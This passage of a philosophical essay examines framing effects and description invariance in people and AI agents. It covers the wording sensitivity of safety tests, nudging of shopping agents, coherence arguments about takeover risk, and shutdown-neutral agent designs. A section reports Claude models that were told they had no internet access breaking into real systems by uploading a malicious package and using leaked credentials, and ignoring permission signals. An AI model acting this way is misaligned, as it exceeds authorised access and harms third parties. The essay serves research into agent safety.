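Now suppose the agent understands the numbers exactly and the wording conveys no extra information. Even then, a change of choice shows an error only if the agent prefers one of the options. An agent that satisfies the completeness and transitivity axioms of expected utility theory will nearly always prefer one, because exact indifference between two complicated options is rare. If it has such a preference and chooses differently under different wordings, it must have chosen the worse option at least once.

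McKenzie and colleagues see no good reason for a rational agent to have complete preferences. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price at which they would switch from wanting the hat to wanting the money. Completeness requires such a price for everything, down to a fraction of a cent. If a rational agent's preferences may be incomplete, it can face two options, neither better than the other, choose a different one under each wording, and never choose anything worse than what it could have had.

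Indifference would permit the same behaviour as a gap in the agent's preferences. The usual way to tell them apart is to sweeten one of the options, which means improving it very slightly. If the agent was indifferent between a and b, and a+ is slightly better than a, the agent must now prefer a+ to b. If the agent had no ranking of a and b, it may have no ranking of a+ and b either.

The test would change the disease problem so that the certain programme saves 201 people rather than 200. Both original programmes save 200 on average, so an agent that cares only about the average is indifferent between them and may choose either under any wording. Once the certain programme saves 201, this agent should choose it in both frames. An agent that is torn between guaranteeing some survivors and keeping the chance that everybody survives may still be torn at 201. It probably would not be torn at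 500, and if the word "die" still made it choose the gamble, the defence from incomplete preferences would no longer apply.

In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie say that gaps of this kind can arise in two ways. One is that an agent's values may be imprecise. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who counts one quality as two to three times as important as another. This person must rank an item that scores 5 on both qualities above one that scores 4 on the more important quality and 6 on the other, because a one-point gain on the less important quality can't make up for the one-point loss. But if the second item scores 7.5 on the less important quality, the gain is 2.5 points, and whether that is enough depends on the true weight between two and three, if there is one, and there may not be.

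Values may also conflict. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime who had to choose between leaving France to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother, who depended on him. The student ranks the options one way as a citizen and the other way as a son, and has no principle for choosing between the rankings. A slightly better chance of reaching the army would not resolve his dilemma.

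When a gap in an agent's preferences comes from imprecision, Sher and McKenzie regard a framing effect in a single choice as neither good nor bad, provided that the agent never takes an option it ranks below another. This view covers only unranked options, and an observer who sees the agent choose differently under two wordings can't tell from that alone whether the agent has a gap or has made a mistake. The view also covers only single choices, which leaves open whether a series of them can add up to a loss. It wouldn't apply to the agent with the tickets, at least as described, because that agent strictly prefers one ticket in each frame and will pay to have it.

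### Whether people accept the principle

Defenders of invariance have often appealed to the judgment of the people who violate it. Kahneman wrote in 2002 that people who show framing effects wish their minds could avoid them. As McKenzie and colleagues note, he and Tversky supported such claims with anecdotes and never reported how many participants felt this way. In 1993, Frisch reported that among participants who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, 69 percent in one experiment and 47 percent in another said the versions deserved the same answer.

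People might reject invariance only because they haven't understood the case for it, so McKenzie, Sher, Liu and Leong presented the arguments to participants in three experiments. The first concerned a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80 percent of patients or that 20 percent remain sick. Participants saw the results in a pie chart, which made it clear that the two statements were equivalent. Some also read an argument that the patient should ignore the wording because the outcomes are the same, some read an argument that the wording may convey the doctor's opinion, and others read both or neither. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the wording, and the arguments made no significant difference.

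In the second experiment, participants rated how lean some ground beef was, once when it was labeled "85% lean" and again when it was labeled "15% fat". Forty-five percent gave different ratings. The experimenters then showed participants the two labels side by side, explained that only the framing differed, and let them revise their ratings. Fifteen percent of all participants did so. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to answer differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average was 6.4 among those who had originally given different ratings and 3.3 among the rest. After everyone read arguments for and against invariance, only 2 percent changed their ratings of the beef, and the average reasonableness rating rose from 4.7 to 5.4, so acceptance of invariance fell slightly.

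The third experiment used a version of the disease problem. In the gain frame, 71 percent of participants chose the certain programme, compared with 55 percent in the loss frame, a framing gap of 16 points. Since leakage is doubtful here, participants instead read an argument against invariance based on the idea that a hard problem allows more than one reasonable perspective, and that different descriptions may bring out different ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants whose own choices had changed with the frame rated the reasonableness of such changes at 1.3, and the others rated it at 0.1. Reading the arguments did not change either group's ratings much.

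These results undermine the claim that people who violate invariance generally regard their own answers as errors, but they don't establish that the answers are reasonable. Participants who had just given two different answers had some motive to defend them, and the figures for the disease problem include only the 53 percent who passed a comprehension check on the arguments. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that other wordings of the arguments might have had other effects, and they cite a 2022 study by Nielsen and Rehbeck that got rather different results with a different approach.

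### Agamemnon's two descriptions

In the cases so far, the agent either learned something from the wording or lacked a preference. In *Against extensionality*, Bermúdez defends a more surprising case, in which an agent knows that two descriptions refer to the same outcome and still ranks it differently under each.

His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play of that name. His fleet is on its way to attack Troy when the wind drops and leaves it stranded at Aulis. A prophet tells him that the goddess Artemis is displeased and that the wind will return only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon can think of her death as following Artemis's will or as murdering his daughter. If he refuses, he fails his ships and his people. According to Bermúdez, his preferences are:

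following Artemis's will ≻ failing his ships and people ≻ murdering his daughter

The first and last items are the same act, and Agamemnon knows it. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical.

An obvious objection is that Agamemnon's preferences are simply cyclical. If we replace both descriptions of the sacrifice with "Iphigenia dies", he prefers her death to refusing the sacrifice, and also prefers refusing it to her death. If he knows that both descriptions refer to one act, he seems unable to treat these as preferences about different options.

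Bermúdez replies that people choose between outcomes as they conceive of them, never between bare outcomes. The sacrifice under one description is therefore a separate object of preference from the sacrifice under the other, and the ranking contains three items in a line. He supports this by arguing that people prefer things for reasons, and that which reasons they can see depends on how they frame the situation. To Shakespeare's Macbeth, killing King Duncan can look like bravely taking the throne or like murdering a guest and kinsman, and within either frame the reasons that belong to the other almost disappear. Doing justice to a hard decision therefore requires considering it in more than one frame, which may leave a person with conflicting preferences. Bermúdez argues that these preferences are rational because a rational process produced them.

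Gustafsson's objection to dividing outcomes as finely as one likes also applies to this reply, so Bermúdez needs some limit, which he bases on the complexity of the decision. In *Frame It Again*, he separates Agamemnon's case from laboratory results such as those from an experiment with a shared pool of points. Participants left more points in the pool when deciding how many to take than they contributed when deciding how many to give, although both versions offered the same possible final totals. Someone who starts with 500 points and takes 250 ends up with 750, as does someone who starts with 1,000 and gives 250. Bermúdez doesn't claim that this effect is rational.

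Another objection accepts that Agamemnon is torn but denies that he has the preferences Bermúdez lists. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon may think that obedience to a goddess matters more than loyalty to the fleet, and that his daughter's life matters more than either. These are judgments about what counts in favour of each act, and he still has to weigh them before he prefers one act overall. Sher and McKenzie are more sympathetic to Bermúdez but similarly treat the case as a value conflict, like that of Sartre's student. Each way of seeing the sacrifice gives a complete ranking, but Agamemnon may have no complete ranking when he considers them together.

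Sher and McKenzie also distinguish the description someone gives an agent from the agent's own conception of the problem. Description invariance is about the description given, but Bermúdez's argument is mostly about the agent's conception, which limits how much sensitivity to wording it can excuse. If Agamemnon keeps both conceptions in mind, it shouldn't matter whether a messenger asks him to "obey Artemis" or to "kill Iphigenia", because he will think of the other description anyway. An agent whose decision changes with the messenger's phrase has considered only one side. The skill Bermúdez admires might therefore make an agent less susceptible to other people's wording.

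Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, model how that one-sidedness could arise. They represent a decision as a judgment on a target proposition, such as "sacrificing Iphigenia is better than refusing". Before judging that proposition, the agent considers a series of background propositions in order, and it has an initial disposition to accept or not accept each one. If a disposition fits what the agent has already accepted, the agent follows it. If not, the agent sticks to the logical consequences of what it accepted earlier.

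Suppose that Agamemnon is disposed to accept both "one must always obey a goddess" and "one must never kill one's child". If the messenger's words lead him to consider obedience first, he accepts that principle, concludes that he must go ahead with the sacrifice, and overrides his disposition to accept the other principle. If he considers his duty as a father first, he reaches the opposite decision by equally valid steps. In Gold and List's account, a framing effect occurs exactly when two conditions hold: different presentations lead the agent to consider the propositions in different orders, and those orders lead to different decisions. The second condition depends on what they call implicitly inconsistent dispositions. Agamemnon's are inconsistent in this way because he is disposed to accept two principles that each look acceptable alone but imply opposite decisions in this case.

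Gold and List place the failure of rationality in the agent's dispositions, and the wording only reveals it. An agent that made its principles consistent would reach the same decision whatever order it considered the relevant propositions in. Bermúdez could answer that in a real dilemma, the inconsistency is a sign that the agent has taken both duties seriously. But that answer gives Agamemnon no method for choosing between them, and Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that decision theory still lacks a good account of how to reconcile conflicting values.

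Reframing looks more useful in Bermúdez's other main example, self-control. Psychologists offered children a small treat now or a larger one if they waited. Children encouraged to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" held out for an average of 13 minutes, compared with 5 for children who thought of them as "yummy and chewy". Adults can do something similar by describing the later reward as having resisted temptation. If they prefer that to giving in, they can wait without acting against their preferences. But this may not require any violation of invariance. Bermúdez suggests that resisting may be valuable as a sign of how the person will behave in future, and in that case the new description includes a real benefit that the old one left out.

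### Meeting at the red box

Wording can also matter because other agents are reading it. Suppose two agents who cannot communicate each choose one of three boxes, and they win a prize only if they choose the same one. Two boxes are white and one is red. The colour has no effect on the prize, so agents who consider only the payoffs would treat the boxes as interchangeable. If they pick at random, they will choose the same box with probability 1/3. If both choose the red box because it stands out, they will win every time.

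The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to such solutions, which he called focal points, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Meeting at any of the three boxes is an equilibrium, because an agent who expects the other to choose a particular box does best to choose it too. The payoffs therefore give no reason to favour one box, so people who coordinate successfully must be using something other than the payoffs.

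Michael Bacharach, an economist at Oxford, later made the players' descriptions part of the game itself. In what he called variable frame theory, a player can only choose under descriptions that come to mind. Someone who hasn't noticed the colours can do no better than "pick a box". Someone who has noticed them can also "pick the red box" or "pick a white box". Suppose each player notices the colours with probability v, and everyone who notices chooses red. A player who has noticed will then meet the other with this probability:

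v + (1 − v)/3

If v is one half, this is 2/3, twice the chance of meeting when both pick at random. If everyone who notices chooses a white box instead, they may pick different white boxes, and the chance falls to v/2 + (1 − v)/3, or 5/12 for the same v. Choosing red is better for both players, but a player who expects the other to prefer white still does best to choose white, so individual calculation does not quite settle which colour to choose. In Bacharach's work on team reasoning, each player settles this by asking "what should we do?" and then doing their part.

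Bermúdez uses the same shift to explain cooperation in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both do best if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other is safer hunting hares. A hunter who thinks about what is best for "us" favours the stag.

An agent that always picks the red box doesn't violate description invariance, because it would pick the same box if someone called it "the box that isn't white". Wording matters when it determines which features the agents notice. Two agents trying to choose the same box may have to guess if they read about "boxes 1, 2 and 3", but can both choose the red one if they read about "a red box and two white ones". It is rational for their choices to differ between these descriptions, but only if each expects the other to have read the same description and to find the same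 feature salient. The voting problem in which 82 language models became much more cooperative under cooperative wording might be such a case, if the models assumed that the other voters had read that wording too. This defence doesn't apply to decisions that involve nobody else.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether models find the same focal points as people and as each other. They used 28 questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which about 50 people saw a list and tried to choose the same item as an unknown partner. Their main comparison covered seven models with downloadable weights, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

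They scored coordination as the probability that two randomly selected answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice therefore scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a list of five options scores 5. Pooled together, the seven models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family did better among themselves. On the Nottingham questions, the Llama models scored 2.50 with each other, compared with 2.18 for people.

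Models and people often singled out different options. People guessing a partner's choice among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 mostly said 2000, while many models picked 1979, the only prime number. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, and models tended to pick whichever option came first. When the experimenters recommended picking an option entirely different from the others, the models nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. In the version that asked for coordination, however, they only matched the human score. Telling each model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham raised the models' overall scores to the human level or above.

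More reasoning did not reliably help. At a higher reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option. Aharon and colleagues call this an arbitrary rule, and it failed in their experiment because the order of the list varied between runs. But the prompts they print don't mention that the order varied. A model that assumed its partner saw the same list had some reason to choose the first item, just as two people facing the same row of white boxes might both choose the one on the left.

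## The case that framing sensitivity makes AI agents unsafe

An agent may have good reasons to respond to wording and still be dangerous to the people who rely on it. These people, some of whom run thousands of copies at once, have to predict what it will do from its past behavior, and they need to know that a stranger can't redirect it by rewriting a web page.

### What a test under one wording can miss

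Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that to trust another agent, human or artificial, we need its values to be reasonable, meaning within the range that a pluralistic society can accept, and coherent, meaning that its choices in different cases fit together. Even if an agent has chosen well every time so far, its record is little help in predicting what it will do if its choice in one situation doesn't indicate what it would choose in a similar one. They conclude that coherence is probably necessary for trusting an autonomous agent to act safely outside its training conditions.

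Their own experiment compared options that had more or less of some desirable feature, not equivalent descriptions of one option. But an agent's inconsistency is hardest to justify when only the wording changes. Safety testers test a model on a limited set of prompts and infer how it will behave on the many others users will write. Two prompts that describe the same situation in different words are about as alike as two prompts can be. If the model is safe on one and unsafe on the other, an inference to less similar prompts looks weaker still.

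*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) measures how much a safety test can miss when it uses only one wording of each prompt. The experimenters gave five models 370 safety-test prompts in their original form and as paraphrases, Chinese translations, mixed-language versions and indirect phrasings. Paraphrasing hardly changed the average refusal rates. GPT-4o refused 90.8 percent of the original prompts and 88.4 percent of the paraphrases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4 and 71.6 percent.

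The average rate of unsafe answers can stay the same across wordings even when different requests produce them. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 requests out of 100 under one wording and to 10 under another. Somebody who tries both wordings will get unsafe answers to 10 requests if the two sets are the same, but to 20 if they don't overlap. In the experiment, between 12 and 28 percent of requests, depending on the model, produced an unsafe answer under at least one of the five forms, which was more than under the worst single form.

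Random variation doesn't explain the result. When the experimenters repeated the original prompts, the safety verdict never changed, even though 98 percent of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers were worded differently. The result also barely changed when they counted only the rewordings that a judge model rated as keeping the request's intent. The failures overlapped, so fewer requests produced at least one unsafe answer than the 26 to 58 percent expected if the five forms had failed independently. Testers can therefore learn a good deal about the other wordings by testing one, but a single-wording test understates the risk.

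Safety tests have the same weakness, because developers often use a language model to grade them. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes a test in which one judge model received 12 versions of its instructions. Depending on the version, the judge classed between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful. Some versions differed in structure as well as wording, but the range was large even among those that differed only in wording. It averaged 10.8 percentage points across six models, compared with 13.4 for all versions. A model's safety score could therefore improve because someone had edited the judge's instructions.

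Other results are more reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models weigh protection against consequences, tested whether rewording its questions changed its results. One model rewrote 285 questions, two others judged the rewrites, and 262 passed. The main results held up under these rewrites, though the study's authors warn that other rewordings might have an effect. The study also measures overall rates, which can stay the same while individual answers change in opposite directions, as happened with the refusals.

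A defender of agents that respond to wording could reply that trust requires predictability, not invariance. If an agent always took the safe option under gain wording and always gambled under loss wording, a tester who had tried both could predict it perfectly. Giving the same harmful answer under every wording also doesn't make an agent safer, which is why Ajayi and colleagues ask for reasonable values as well as coherent ones. This reply works when testers know which features of the wording matter and can test them all. The refusal results suggest this is difficult, since different requests failed under different forms and no single extra wording would have exposed every failure.

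### Nudges on a shopping page

Unpredictable behaviour is worse when somebody else can choose the wording. A shopping agent reads pages written by sellers, who want it to buy their products. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh use "mecha-nudging" to mean subtle changes in presentation that influence AI agents without making the page much worse for people.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built software that edits web pages before an agent reads them. In a simulated online shop, the agent had two product pages open and had to put one product in its cart. The products were from the same category, with similar prices and ratings. The experimenters added a one-line nudge below the title of one product, or left both pages unchanged. Fifty pairs of products, ten nudges and three conditions made 1,500 arrangements. The experimenters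 tested seventeen models from 2024 and 2025 on these, then on further sets in which the two products had the same rating, or the same rating and price, for a total of more than 80,000 trials. Thirty people also made 50 choices each from the original set.

The table shows how many percentage points the probability of choosing a product changed when the agent viewed it first and when it carried a nudge. "Matched" means both products had the same rating and price.

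| | Viewed first, original | Nudged, original | Viewed first, matched | Nudged, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 37.2 | −23.5 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 31.2 | −47.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 30.7 | −39.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 13.4 | −5.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 1.4 | −12.8 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 0.5 | 92.7 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

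Several models responded to the nudges about three times as strongly as people did, while others barely responded. The effects on models were much larger when the products were matched, but no people took that version of the test. People might also follow a nudge more often when nothing else separates two products.

None of the ten nudges merely redescribed the product. Free shipping and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" improved the deal, and a notice that the buyer could not return the product made it worse. The rest added information, such as that the product was a best seller or that a newer version existed. Cherep and colleagues class two of the nudges as "negative framing", but both contain facts that a careful shopper would want to know. The most effective nudge was the claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. If true, that is a good reason to choose it over another product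 with the same price and rating.

A perfectly description-invariant agent could therefore have produced the same results. The experiment is better evidence that the agents were gullible, since they acted on claims that a seller could have made up. An agent can correct that fault by checking claims or trusting their source less, and neither requires it to treat equivalent descriptions alike.

Changing the order in which an agent sees products comes closest to changing only the presentation. Choosing by position does the user no harm when two products are equally good, but GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the product it saw first, even when the other had a better rating. Neither ratings nor prices significantly affected its choices. GPT-5 and o3, both reasoning models, showed no significant order effect when the products had equal ratings.

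### Cues that help and cues that hurt

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) uses a simpler game to show when following a cue reduces an agent's earnings. The experimenters gave 14 models a table of hidden prizes in which each column was a basket. The agent could spend points to uncover cells before choosing a basket, and it earned the basket's value minus the points it had spent. The experimenters compared the models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study.

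In some trials, the game offered a default basket at the start. People accepted it 88 percent of the time, but chose the same basket 51 percent of the time when there was no default. GPT-4o and three other models accepted it every time. Accepting the default increased earnings because the experimenters had made it the basket with the most prizes. People's average earnings rose from 161 points to 175, and nearly all the models earned between 175 and 179.

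In other trials, the game suggested a basket at random and uncovered one of its valuable cells for free. People accepted 35 percent of the suggestions made at the start, while GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting accepted 64 percent. Most models earned 137 to 166 points in these trials, compared with 171 to 174 for people. Following cues had helped the models when the cue pointed to a good basket, but it didn't help when the cue was random. How well such an agent serves its user therefore depends on who designed the page.

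These cues weren't redescriptions either. The default was evidence of a basket's value, the suggestion came with a free cell, and highlighting, a third type of nudge, made one row cheaper to uncover. The timing of suggestions looks more like framing. o3 Mini accepted 7 percent of the suggestions that came after a provisional choice, and people accepted 25 percent. Cherep and colleagues point out that timing does not change what a suggestion is worth. But an agent that has already chosen a basket may know more about the alternatives, which would justify some of the difference.

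In an interview for *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), Cherep said that third parties could exploit this sensitivity to influence the agents people delegate to. He said that developers may be able to detect and remove malicious attacks, but nudges are part of everyday decisions, so agents have to cope with them.

Two findings suggest that agents can be made less sensitive to framing. The strongest reasoning models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people in how often they followed defaults and suggestions. But in the default trials, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much on its low reasoning setting as on its minimal one, and over 100 times as much on medium, which gives operators a reason to use the minimal setting, where it is more easily influenced. In the shopping experiment, telling six models that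 the user didn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of the nudges, though users can only warn an agent about cues they anticipate.

Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment with gain and loss wordings provides cleaner evidence that redescription alone can change a model's answers. A seller could do the same by writing "10 percent of buyers returned it" on a rival's page and "90 percent of buyers kept it" on their own, even if both statements were true of both products. The models in that experiment only answered questions, though, and did not browse web pages or make purchases.

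### One change of wording, many copies

When a company runs many copies of a model with the same instructions, a single edit can affect all of them, whereas a person swayed by a phrase makes one bad decision. Suppose that rewording an instruction gives each of 1,000 agents a 30 percent chance of making a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about 300 agents will make one, and the chance that more than half do is negligible. If all the agents respond the same way, there is a 30 percent chance that all 1,000 will make the mistake. The expected number of mistakes is 300 in both cases, but a majority vote among the agents protects only against independent mistakes.

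*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* found such a shift across a voting test of 82 models from 11 families. The models answered in isolation, without memory of earlier trials. In both versions of the test, people vote for A or B, and those who vote for B die if too few others do the same. Votes for B rose from 4.3 percent overall under the risk wording to 68.8 percent under the cooperation wording. They rose in every family, so buying models from several companies would have given an operator little protection. In 280 answers, the Claude models never chose B under the risk wording and never chose A under the cooperation wording, although about a quarter of their answers in each case chose neither. Mistral's three models went from no votes for B to 60 out of 60. Only the DeepSeek family's shift, from 25 to 35 percent, was too small to be statistically significant.

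The study's two wordings state different rules, although it describes them as logically equivalent. The table shows what happens to a voter under each wording.

| Vote and result | Risk wording | Cooperation wording |
|---|---|---|
| Votes A, most choose A | survives | not stated |
| Votes A, exact tie | survives | not stated |
| Votes A, most choose B | survives | survives |
| Votes B, most choose A | dies | dies |
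| Votes B, exact tie | not stated | not stated |
| Votes B, most choose B | not stated | survives |

Read literally, neither version implies the other. The risk wording doesn't mention that a vote for B could help anyone, while the cooperation wording states that everyone will survive if most people choose B. Most readers would fill the gaps in the same way, and the two versions then describe the same game except in an exact tie, which is very unlikely in a vote of all humanity. Neither wording mentions that everyone also survives if everyone chooses A.

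These omissions give a reader with fixed values some reason to answer the two versions differently. A voter who cares only about surviving should choose A under either wording, even on the literal reading, because A is never worse for that voter than B. The cooperation wording gives a voter who also cares about others a reason to choose B, but the risk wording doesn't. The cooperation wording may also lead a model to expect more votes for B, which would make B safer. The 64.5-point gap is therefore strong evidence that changing a prompt moves many models together, but weaker evidence that they violate description invariance. Stating the missing outcomes in both versions would make the test fairer.

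The votes also complicate the idea that a shared shift causes the harm, because the most deaths would occur when agents read different wordings and can't coordinate. If the 1,542 clear votes under the risk wording had been an election, B would have lost and its 70 voters would have died. Under the cooperation wording, B had a majority, so everyone would have survived. But if both groups had voted in one election, B would have received 1,198 of the 3,016 votes, or 40 percent. It would have lost, and all 1,198 of its voters would have died.

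Invariance would have prevented that mixture, since the agents would have voted the same way whichever wording they read. But it would not have made their errors independent, because copies of an invariant model share its mistakes under every wording. Invariance does remove one easy way to change the behaviour of all the copies at once, which is to reword the problem.

Reasoning also seems to reduce the shift. Among answers with thinking enabled, B's share was 0.3 percent under the risk wording and 25.4 percent under the cooperation wording, a gap of about 25 points. Among the other answers, the gap was about 76 points. This comparison was exploratory. The two groups also differed greatly in size, with 362 and 1,278 answers per wording, so they may have contained different mixes of models.

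### When the description is false

Some dangerous responses to a prompt do not involve equivalent descriptions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had to find a secret in a fictional organisation's systems. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

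The statement "You have no internet access" was false because it described an isolated exercise, so it was not equivalent to an accurate description of the models' situation. An invariant agent would have responded the same way to every equivalent wording of that statement, so invariance alone would not have prevented the break-ins. The agent would also have needed to notice that the statement was false and act accordingly.

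Claude Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that it was dealing with real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident on its own, they judged that 79 percent probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1 percent as real in its reasoning. Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, yet it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of them. It abandoned its original route only after a line of text stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

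Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, responded more to signs that it lacked permission. It acted against a real company's website in about 69 percent of unedited replays, in 23 percent when a banner said that access was not permitted, and in none when a note from the operator prohibited it. A safe agent should change its behaviour in response to the banner and the note, because they contained new information. An agent that treated every change in its text as mere rewording would have continued to act against the website.

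Presentation did matter in some of the tests. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, and in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note the operators would not read. Anthropic also reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but stopped in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Nothing in those turns had cancelled the instruction, so this drop is closer to a failure of invariance than the response to the false prompt was.

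## The case that a lack of coherence makes AI agents safer

An agent swayed by wording is hard to test and easy to manipulate. But the best-known story of an AI catastrophe is about an agent that wants one outcome and works towards it in every situation, however it is described. If that consistency is what makes the agent dangerous, an agent whose priorities change with the description might be less of a threat, and the pressures that make agents coherent might also make them more dangerous.

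### From coherence to danger

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, questions the story in which the owner of a paperclip company asks a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine overthrows governments and covers the planet with factories. To do this, the machine must be "supercoherent" as well as clever, pursuing one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that intelligence brings such consistency. When language models misbehave, they do something ill-conceived that depends on small details, including the phrasing of the prompt, and are almost never pursuing some other clear goal. He expects failures of this kind to resemble industrial accidents more than a takeover.

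Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a small survey. Some researchers in neuroscience and machine learning ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and he admits that a clever creature may look incoherent only because people don't understand its plans. Anthropic has since tried to measure the relationship directly in AI models, although *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes that the measure offers any reassurance.

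Sohl-Dickstein treats sensitivity to phrasing as a symptom of incoherence. The argument that this sensitivity protects people extends his view and isn't one he makes himself. Suppose an agent takes 100 equal steps, each towards some harmful outcome or away from it. An agent that always wants the outcome ends up 100 steps closer, while one that the wording of each task sends either way at random typically ends up about 10 steps from where it started. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the underlying point with two people who keep swapping the driver's seat because they want to go to different places. They cover less distance in either direction than one determined driver would.

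This protection works only if different frames lead the agent to opposing choices on matters that affect safety. An agent's choice between a certain rescue and a gamble may change with the wording, while it tries to acquire more computers under every wording. Different goals can also require the same means. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that self-preservation helps with a wide range of final goals. An agent that wants speed under one wording and low cost under another could therefore want to stay switched on under both. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, and that some of them, such as respect for what people want, could outweigh self-preservation. That reply depends on what the agent values, so it doesn't help with an agent whose goals are bad in every frame.

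The last step is the claim that pushing agents towards coherence also pushes them towards danger. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah denied that coherence alone leads to danger. A goal-directed agent, in the sense used here, is disposed to choose actions for their contribution to a stable outcome across many situations. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. Its twitching is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does in each possible history and 0 to anything else. Any behaviour is optimal under some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so coherence doesn't entail goal-directedness. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), broadly agreed with Shah, though he later lost confidence in the two definitions the post relied on.

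Shah's construction also applies to the agent with the tickets. A utility function could assign 1 to taking the sure ticket after reading "keep" and 1 to taking the gamble after reading "lose". By this standard the agent is already coherent, so requiring it to be coherent changes nothing. The requirement rules out behavior only if something limits what the agent can care about. Gustafsson met the same difficulty when people divided outcomes as finely as they liked.

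Grace places that limit in the agent's own motives. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades for $2 to a version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that includes morning classes they can't attend. If the assistant's actual motives are to get a good membership and save money, it has a reason to change its behaviour and will do so, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence.

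Grace also guesses that an agent that becomes more coherent will keep roughly the goals it had before and waste less in pursuing them. For example, an agent that has been trading each red ball for anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate of about 12, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated goal. She concludes that the pressure toward coherence leans "at least weakly toward risk". She doesn't know how strong that pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent.

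Commenting on Grace's essay, Shah agreed that the argument works for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things, but denied that an intelligent agent must care about such things. Ngo objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent, as opposed to one in a formal model, to maximise expected utility. He compared utilities to game characters' health points, which are related to health but would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver.

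Applied to framing effects, Grace's argument seems to support only a modest conclusion. An assistant that was no longer swayed by how a choice is worded would pursue its existing aims with less waste, which would increase whatever good or harm those aims lead to. The case that incoherence is safer therefore depends on expecting developers to get an agent's aims wrong.

### Gaps that designers put in on purpose

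Accidental wavering is an unreliable safeguard because nobody chose where it occurs. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a deliberate safeguard, meant to keep an agent from resisting shutdown even if its developers failed to give it good goals.

It is difficult to keep an agent with complete preferences neutral about when it is shut down. Even if it is exactly indifferent between an early shutdown and a late one, a slight improvement to either breaks the tie, as a 201st survivor did in the disease problem. If the agent expects one more paperclip from a late shutdown, it could resist being shut down early, and if it expects one fewer, it could seek early shutdown.

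Thornley's solution is to train the agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. For an agent that cares about paperclips, they might look like this:

- **Both runs last one day:** it prefers five paperclips to four.
- **Both runs last two days:** it prefers 500 paperclips to five.
- **One run lasts a day and the other two:** it has no preference, whatever the numbers.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Ordinarily, an agent that lacks a preference between two options gains one once either option improves enough. Thornley's agent never does, so no number of extra paperclips makes it prefer a longer run.

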